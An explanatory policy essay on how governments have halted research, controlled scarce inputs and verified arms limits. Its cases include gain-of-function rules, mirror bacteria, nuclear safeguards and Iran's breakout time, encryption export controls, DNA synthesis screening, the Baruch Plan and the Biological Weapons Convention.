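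The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society, such as by making a germ more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Borderline proposals go to an independent review body. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The earlier suspension stays in place until the new system is working.

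Scientists who disagree about the research have complained about the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favored stricter controls, said that agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the policy will hinder preparation for future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safer laboratories and better training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Those investments would reduce accidents but do little about a scientist who misuses published results.

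The larger gap is that the policy does not ban privately funded experiments, and it acknowledges that stopping them would require a new statute. An institution that receives federal funds must report any such work each year. A company that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow similar procedures, though refusing could cost it federal funding later. The ban also excludes purely computational research, including the use of software to design new organisms, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

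### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against doing so. Such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

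Two of the signatories write in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working toward mirror bacteria. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories know of nobody still pursuing them. Warnings rarely persuade people to abandon their own research, but it was easier in this case because mirror bacteria did not yet exist and would have few benefits. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) compares them with nuclear weapons, which already existed when governments first tried to control them and which gave their owners a military advantage. The most plausible use of mirror bacteria is to manufacture mirror molecules for medicines, and chemists can already make such molecules without the bacteria.

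Estimates of the time available vary. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that the first mirror organism is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might create one sooner.

By late 2026 many institutions had taken a position on mirror life, but few had made binding rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two private funders had said they would not pay for such work, ECOticias reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants international safeguards in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The American policy of July 2026 goes further. Its funding ban also covers the creation of mirror organisms, although it does not mention their components.

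Scientists disagree about those components. A ribosome assembles a cell's proteins, and many researchers regard a working mirror ribosome as a major step toward a mirror cell. Some want to use one to make drugs. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the biologist Sebastian Oehm argues for setting the limit well short of the final danger, because even a slight violation of a limit set just before it could be disastrous. Other proposals include limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell.

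David Perrin, a biochemist who doubts the danger, told the magazine that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. If he is right, a ban would still give up very little, because the expected benefits of building mirror bacteria are small. Researchers can also test much of the argument on individual mirror molecules without building a bacterium. Arrow and Fisher's argument for leaving the valley undammed therefore applies unusually well to mirror bacteria.

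Agreement among scientists may not be enough to halt research, however, as the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui showed in 2018. In 2015, the organizers of an international summit had declared it irresponsible to create a baby from a gene-edited embryo before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also forbade it but set no clear penalty. He Jiankui did it anyway and announced the birth of twin girls. Several foreign scientists had known of the plan, and some had objected privately, but none stopped it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and China later made the practice a specific crime.

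The punishment may discourage others, but it could not undo the edits. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* argues that any system of rules must allow for some people breaking them, and that with other dangerous technologies the damage can still be limited afterward. With mirror bacteria, that might be impossible. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for the United States to work openly with China on shared restraint and to renounce mirror life even if it suspects someone else of pursuing it. The paper argues that secrecy is infeasible, because the materials and skills are available worldwide, and would probably provoke the competition it is supposed to prevent.

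### Was Asilomar an easy case?

People who propose a halt to research often cite Asilomar. Skeptics reply that it succeeded only because few laboratories could do the work, public money paid for nearly all of it, and the feared hazard turned out to be small.

Research can be hard to halt even when few laboratories are involved. In early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the decisive neutron experiment, and they still could not agree to withhold their results. Berg's group was better placed than Szilárd because its members were leaders of the field and asked colleagues to postpone experiments, whereas Szilárd was asking scientists to hide results they already had. A small field also helps only if everyone working in it is known. While Western biologists were debating containment, the Soviet Union was secretly starting to use genetic engineering in its biological weapons program.

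The point about public money is stronger. A biologist who ignored the 1974 letter risked offending the agency that funded the laboratory, and NIH later made that pressure formal. Berg accepted much of this objection in a 2008 essay in *Nature*, warning that it would be too late for such an agreement once corporate scientists dominated a field. That is a serious obstacle to a pause in AI training, which private companies mostly fund.

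The 1974 recombinant DNA halt ended well because the hazard turned out to be small. Nobody knew that at the time, so it cannot explain why scientists complied. But it allowed NIH to relax its rules as the evidence came in, just as the first biotechnology companies were beginning to want the freedom to use the technique. If the danger had been real, NIH would have had to keep strict limits despite growing commercial pressure, and a single serious escape could have made Asilomar a notorious failure. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will accept a short halt, but weak evidence that they would accept a long one.

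### When a halt holds

Each of the American halts in biology had to last until officials produced something to replace it.

| Halt | Began | Rules that followed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA letter | July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
| H5N1 researchers' pause | January 2012 | US policies, February 2013 | 13 months |
| Funding pause on three kinds of virus | October 2014 | Health department rules, December 2017 | 38 months |
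| Order on gain-of-function research | May 2025 | Government-wide policy, July 2026 | 14 months |

All four waits were shorter than the four-year average that GAO found for regulations, largely because officials wrote guidelines and funding policies instead. Only the recombinant DNA moratorium had a scheduled meeting, Asilomar, at which scientists could replace the complete halt with interim safeguards. The meeting took place seven months after the moratorium began. A government that orders a halt should therefore start writing simple temporary rules at once.

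Halts have held best when someone controlled something researchers needed. Breit's committee had the journals' cooperation, and NIH controlled grants. Halts have also held when researchers gave up little by complying, because the halt was brief or narrow or because authors kept credit for their discoveries. Joliot's team, by contrast, had much to lose by waiting and little reason to believe that others would wait too.

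A halt is in trouble when its deadline passes and nobody has drafted a replacement, or when officials exempt a large share of the projects it was meant to stop. Other warning signs are research moving to private funders or to countries that have not joined, and scientists having nobody to tell when they hear of a planned violation, as seems to have happened with He Jiankui. For mirror bacteria, Oehm thinks research is already weakening some of the possible limits while scientists are still discussing where to set them.

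## Controlling the materials a dangerous technology needs

A determined group can ignore a halt on research, but it still needs materials and equipment. A chokepoint is a scarce input or supplier that a dangerous technology needs and a state can control. The best-known example is the fuel for nuclear weapons. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are much harder to obtain than the knowledge of how to use them.

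In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. In under three years they had a design that experts thought would work. A country with such a design would still have needed fuel. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only slightly heavier. Weapon designers want about 90 percent uranium-235, so a state typically passes uranium gas through thousands of spinning centrifuges, each of which raises the proportion a little. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

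Either route usually takes years and requires specialized plants. The chokepoint therefore delays the danger and gives other governments more chances to notice it.

### The spread that never came

The United States could not keep the Soviet Union from building a nuclear weapon by withholding uranium, because the Soviets could mine and process their own. In 1949, a US intelligence report predicted that they would most likely have a weapon by mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. They tested one within months, as Carl Robichaud recounts in the magazine Asterisk.

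In March 1963, President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states. His warning drew on a secret study that named eight likely candidates: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. Four of them (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built the bomb, so the list was a reasonable guess. But the study wrongly expected many more states to follow as costs fell. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and about two dozen others keep some of the technical ability to make them.

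### Counting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made inspection of this material a legal duty for most of the world. States that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but agreed not to help others get them. All other members promised not to acquire the weapons and agreed to accept inspections. In return, they would get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear states would negotiate on disarmament. Hatz reviews an argument that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

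The treaty leaves nuclear material under national control, whereas the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put it under an international body. Inspectors therefore must check whether a state has secretly moved any of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this through a system called safeguards.

Safeguards begin when a state declares what nuclear material it has, where the material is, and how each plant works. It must send preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and inspectors use the plant's design to choose where to take measurements.

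Plant operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. At the end of each period they compare the material they should have with the material they can find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Accounting for nuclear material is fairly simple at most reactors, because the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count. Enrichment and reprocessing plants handle gases, liquids and powders, some of which stick in pipes and filters, so the measured amount rarely matches the records exactly. The IAEA compares any gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture. A plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within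 1 percent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so accounting alone could not establish whether any was missing.

Inspectors take their own measurements, check seals and cameras, and collect dust and other samples that can reveal undeclared work. They have to allow for deception, such as a state borrowing material from another site during an inspection or replacing missing fuel with dummies.

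The IAEA decides how often to check each material by estimating how quickly a state could turn it into metal parts for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match this "conversion time". The table gives the conversion times and the agency's traditional detection goals.

| Material | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
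|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Monthly inspections are poorly matched to the conversion time for metal. A state that took metal just after one inspection could finish making it into bomb parts about three weeks before the next. However, the conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built the facilities, tested the process and made every other part of the bomb, and they exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly.

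Counting declared material also cannot reveal a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a covert weapons program while belonging to the NPT. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that accept it. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements also had a protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states, but for 61 others it could draw that conclusion only about declared material.

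### Iran's breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. It does not include building the bomb. It depends on the number and quality of the state's centrifuges and on how enriched its uranium already is.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units, and each of Iran's early centrifuges could do about 0.9 units a year. In 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, enough to do this work in about three and a half months. Iran could have gone faster by starting with the low-enriched uranium it already had.

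An agreement with six world powers that year limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 of the early machines. Iran also had to keep enrichment below 3.67 percent and its stock below 300 kilograms. With these limits, the same calculation gives about 13 months. The Obama administration similarly estimated two to three months before the agreement and about a year under it.

The extra time was useful because inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants and would probably have noticed a breakout within weeks. Governments would then have had most of a year to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack.

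President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Critics had objected that the limits on centrifuges would start to expire after ten years, so some of the margin was always temporary. But if the agreement had held, Iran would have had to wait longer, and inspectors would have kept better access in the meantime.

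Uranium enriched to 60 percent is much closer to weapons grade than it sounds. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent means removing about 992 of every 1,000 atoms, and 988 of those are already gone at 60 percent. Going from 60 to 90 percent takes only about 60 units of enrichment work for one bomb. Even the 5,060 centrifuges that the agreement allowed could do that in about five days, not counting the time needed to rearrange them. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

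Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is more than ten significant quantities. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to the uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). A second war, which began on February 28, 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

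By November 2026, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. They also did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it contained any nuclear material. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began.

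Nobody outside Iran can now calculate a reliable breakout time, because outsiders do not know how many centrifuges still work or where the uranium is. The strikes probably set back Iran's ability to enrich, but if Iran can still reach its 60 percent enriched uranium, a small hidden plant could enrich it to weapons grade. A government that bombs the facilities a dangerous technology depends on may gain time without knowing how much.

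### Where the controls failed

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT and called the test a "peaceful" explosion. Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most such crises have involved a dispute over where peaceful use ends. States had to negotiate that boundary, and they adopted controls they could agree on instead of the most foolproof ones. The NPT still lets members enrich uranium and extract plutonium, so a state can get close to a bomb without breaking the treaty.

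India's nuclear test alarmed the countries that sold nuclear equipment. They drew up a list of items they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and the main suppliers formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. A year after the test, the CIA named ten more countries that might build a bomb. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since. The export controls came too late to stop India, but they made the work slower and more expensive for later countries.

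Pakistan got around nuclear export controls with the help of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It bought parts from many companies, some of which may not have known what the parts were for, and had other parts made in countries with weak export controls, such as Malaysia. In October 2003, Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons program that December.

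The Khan network shows that one careless supplier can undermine export controls. It also shows why restricting nuclear fuel works better than restricting equipment. Libya had bought thousands of components and a bomb design, but it had never enriched enough uranium for a weapon.

North Korea is a more serious failure, because inspectors caught the problem early. In 1992 the IAEA found signs that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium program in 1994 but collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, about 14 years after the first warning. Other governments had time to act but did not agree on a response strong enough to stop the program. War would have put millions of South Koreans at risk, and China did not want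 North Korea to collapse.

### Why so few states have the bomb

Material controls cannot explain why some states never built nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan have enrichment plants, and Japan holds several tons of separated plutonium. Both could have built a bomb decades ago. Robichaud argues that most states weighed the benefits and drawbacks of a bomb and decided against building one.

Alliances discouraged many countries from building nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend Germany and Japan, which would have risked that protection by building their own. The Soviet Union kept its allies from trying. However, Britain and France built bombs despite their alliance with the United States, and Sweden abandoned its program without belonging to an alliance.

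Sweden's decision had more to do with domestic politics. The governing party was divided, and the armed forces came to prefer spending the money on ordinary weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs as apartheid was ending. The political scientist Etel Solingen has argued that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment are less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The theory fits South Korea better than China, which built its bomb in 1964, when it was largely closed to the world economy, but kept it after opening up.

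Cost alone is a weaker explanation, because Pakistan and North Korea were poor and both built nuclear weapons. A high price mainly discourages governments that are unsure they want them.

The best evidence for material controls comes from cases where they worked alongside other pressures. In the 1970s, South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Because South Korea needed a foreign supplier, the United States learned of the plan and threatened to reduce its support, and South Korea canceled the purchase. If South Korea had been able to make plutonium quickly at home, American officials might have found out too late to stop it. Material controls probably slowed nuclear programs, while alliances and domestic politics stopped most of them, but there are too few cases to separate these causes with much confidence.

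### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was mostly a government concern. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, feared that its targets would start using it.

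According to Vermeer, the National Security Agency (NSA) first tried to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research, but failed. It then turned to arms export rules, and warned the organizers of a planned cryptography symposium that the event would violate them. The press reported the warning, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA began discussing its concerns with academics, and the two sides agreed that the agency could review some research, within limits.

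For most of the next two decades, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally sell it abroad only if they weakened it or let the authorities obtain the key. But software costs almost nothing to copy. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. A few years later, MIT Press published the program's code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, so anyone overseas could buy a copy and scan it.

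Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users could still get it, including those the NSA may have worried about most. Controls that slow down everyone except the most determined users offer almost no protection against a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

The controls also caused American software companies to lose business to foreign competitors and left ordinary users with weaker security. Engineers built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, where some of it remained long after the rules ended. In 2023, researchers found related flaws in a radio standard used by emergency services. A 1996 report from the US National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Court cases and new legislation weakened the controls, and the government dropped most of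 them within a few years.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

In 2002, scientists announced that they had built poliovirus from chemically synthesized DNA. Biologists can now order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. The company can screen an order by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the mid-2000s, when private developers wrote screening software for companies to use voluntarily.

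The United States made screening a condition of federal research money on November 5, 2026. The May 2025 executive order that suspended gain-of-function funding had also called for this policy. The policy came out 15 months late and will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order.

Under the U.S. policy described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA strand), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software, including by trying to get dangerous orders past it. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years.

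The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, they may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorized. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, worries about the many older machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them together.

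The policy's largest gap is that it does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI reports that major American suppliers support a law covering everyone, partly because careful companies now have to compete with careless ones. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the rules, but neither has passed. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), whose signatories include scientists and former White House officials, also called for mandatory screening.

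Europe had no binding EU-wide screening rule by late 2026 either. The European Commission proposed one in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. Ministers were still debating the act in June 2026, though Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reports that they were divided over drug patents and similar protections, not screening. Britain relies on voluntary guidance. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt them to keep their American customers. That would work better if the rules covered the whole American market.

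Even if most suppliers screen orders well, a buyer who tries several has a good chance of finding one that doesn't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of 90 percent of suppliers recognizing dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. If an attacker then tried five suppliers at random, the chance that at least one would fail to recognize the order would still be 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). Screening becomes much stronger if the first supplier to refuse an order alerts the authorities, as the American policy requires. Monrad and colleagues also want suppliers to prevent attackers from learning which companies might let an order through, so that attackers cannot go straight to the weakest.

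### What makes an input controllable

The three inputs differ in ways that matter more than whether they are physical.

| | Bomb fuel | Encryption software | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a user copy it? | No | Yes, almost for free | Yes, in a laboratory |
| How much does a misuser need? | Kilograms | One copy | One complete set of sequences |
| Who can make it? | A few states | Any skilled programmer | Many companies, and owners of benchtop machines |
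| Who needs it for harmless purposes? | Few users | Almost everyone online | Most biology laboratories |

One kilogram of plutonium is not enough for a bomb, so inspectors can miss a small theft and still prevent a disaster. But because a virus copies itself, a single missed DNA order could be enough to cause one. DNA screening therefore has to be far more reliable than nuclear accounting to give the same protection, yet it currently covers a much smaller share of its market.

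An input is also easier to control when most people do not need it in its dangerous form. Most nuclear power plants run on low-enriched uranium, so governments can restrict highly enriched uranium without shutting down those plants. Encryption could not be separated into safe and dangerous forms, because the same software protects both banks and spies. DNA falls between these two cases, because most researchers never need the sequences of dangerous pathogens, and those who do can explain why. Advanced AI chips are scarce physical goods, like highly enriched uranium, but they have many harmless uses.

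Finally, a chokepoint can disappear as technology improves. The first large American enrichment plant, built during the Second World War, covered more than 40 acres and used enormous amounts of electricity. Iran later built a centrifuge plant small enough to fit inside a mountain at Fordow. Benchtop synthesizers could likewise move DNA production from a few companies into thousands of laboratories. The United States' best chance to control these machines is before they become common, since it can set conditions on new machines much more easily than track down old ones.

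## Agreeing limits with rival states and detecting violations

A government can restrict a dangerous material at home, but a rival may still produce it. To stop the rival, the government usually has to offer limits on its own program. Each side then needs verification, a way to check that the other is complying.

States rarely agree to such limits. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, examines attempts from ancient bans on poison to modern missile treaties to explain why some worked. States first have to want a limit. They weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilizing they think it is, and military value matters most. Most states have given up poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering.

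According to CNAS, states that want a limit can make it work more easily when the rule is clear, armies can obey it in practice, others can check compliance, and only a few countries need to agree. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has a clear rule, and armies give up little by obeying it because they may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Early limits on submarine warfare collapsed because navies found them impractical once fighting began.

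### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when it began planning to put them under international control. In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, led the committee's expert advisers. The committee finished its report in March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls it the most detailed American proposal of the time.

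The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by US government advisers in 1946, argued that inspections alone could never police national nuclear programs. It proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's nuclear raw materials and run every mine, refinery and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations, using fuel treated to make it unusable in weapons, though scientists later learned that such treatment does not work. Any enrichment plant outside the Authority would break the rules, so an inspector who found one would not have to determine its purpose.

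The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain a decisive lead. The United States would hand over its materials, its plants and finally its bombs in stages, but the report did not specify when the country would stop making new bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan depended on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

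President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. On June 14, 1946, he told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

Under Baruch's version, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include atomic attack. It also removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so the Soviet Union could not have blocked a penalty against itself. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would reveal nothing comparable at that stage and could abandon the process once it had the results. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, information about their uranium supplies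 and about the state of their research, and that the United States was asking for both before deciding whether to continue.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States refused to give up its bombs before controls were working. Soviet officials feared that inspectors would identify targets for an American attack and that the United States would dominate any UN agency. In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in effect ended the plan.

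Baruch's focus on the veto was probably a mistake. If a great power had broken the treaty, a Soviet veto could not have stopped the other members from responding as they wished, even by going to war. Baruch also made compromise harder by telling the American public that the veto issue was essential.

### Could the two sides have agreed?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for any of several reasons. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. The plan's stages created a similar problem, because whichever side moved first would give something up before knowing whether the other would follow. Historians also doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

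American support was weak too. Many officials expected the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe and give the United States an advantage in negotiations. They also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. One US war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. But in September 1944, two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so their estimate was off by less than a year. Officials had a strong reason to bargain early only if they believed Bush and Conant rather than Groves.

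Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy alone would probably not have produced a deal. They think a deal would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or roughly equal military power on both sides. They were judging a single case, with far less evidence on Soviet decisions than on American ones. Their conclusion is still convincing because, although dropping Baruch's changes would have removed some Soviet objections, Stalin had committed himself fully to a bomb after Hiroshima.

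The most likely missed opportunity came earlier, in 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating before anyone had a weapon. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so the offer would have revealed less than the two leaders feared. No one can know whether Stalin would have responded.

Less than a year passed between the creation of the Acheson-Lilienthal committee and the final vote, so slow diplomacy does not explain why the negotiations failed. But both countries could keep working on bombs in the meantime, so the Soviet Union lost nothing by delaying. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

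Several American generals wanted instead to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. Truman's government did not attack, because the public was tired of war and the Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe in response. Officials also did not know how close the Soviets were to a bomb, so they saw no urgent need to attack, just as they had seen none to compromise. The UN dissolved its commission in 1952, as *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts, and most states accepted nuclear inspections only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

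### A ban without inspections

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Officials considered them unreliable in battle and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. They were also cheap enough for poorer countries to copy, so the United States had more to lose than to gain from their spread. Nixon didn't need a treaty or a new law, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

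The Soviet Union had wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons first. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they may work with dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes, such as making vaccines. Whether a laboratory can legally grow anthrax therefore depends on what its owner intends, and Oppenheimer's group had tried to spare its inspectors from having to judge intent.

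The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. American officials accepted this partly because they doubted that anyone could reliably find a small hidden laboratory. They had also already decided that biological weapons were not worth having, so they saw even an unverified ban on everyone else as a gain. This was a reasonable bargain if other governments saw as little value in the weapons as they did.

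Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, which appeared to develop civilian medicines but secretly worked on weapons that the treaty banned. The wider program eventually employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed that the United States was cheating too, until he visited American sites in late 1991. Inspectors might have missed many Soviet laboratories, but inspections of American ones would have made it harder for Soviet officials to believe that the United States was also breaking the treaty.

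### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records.

The meat story was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it by eating infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory, and the United States raised the matter publicly in 1980. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon to give up biological weapons, considered the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1988, Soviet officials presented their account in the United States and persuaded many scientists there.

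The wider program came to light in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described its work. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had continued in violation of the treaty and that military work had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk.

Meselson then led a team to the city. The researchers worked out where the victims had been on April 2 and found that most had been in a narrow band running downwind from the laboratory. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther along the same line. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

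The main evidence was the victims' locations and the wind direction, which an investigator with access to Sverdlovsk in April 1979 could probably have gathered within weeks. Other governments had a usable sign of danger at the time but no right to send an investigator, and it took 13 years to get an admission.

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating rules to add verification to the treaty. States would declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it would not catch determined cheats and could expose biodefense work and companies' trade secrets.

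The first American objection is strong against routine visits, since a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. It is weaker against investigations of suspicious outbreaks, where patients and weather records can provide evidence outside the laboratory's control. The second objection, that openness reassures a rival but can also give away secrets, had also troubled the negotiators in 1946.

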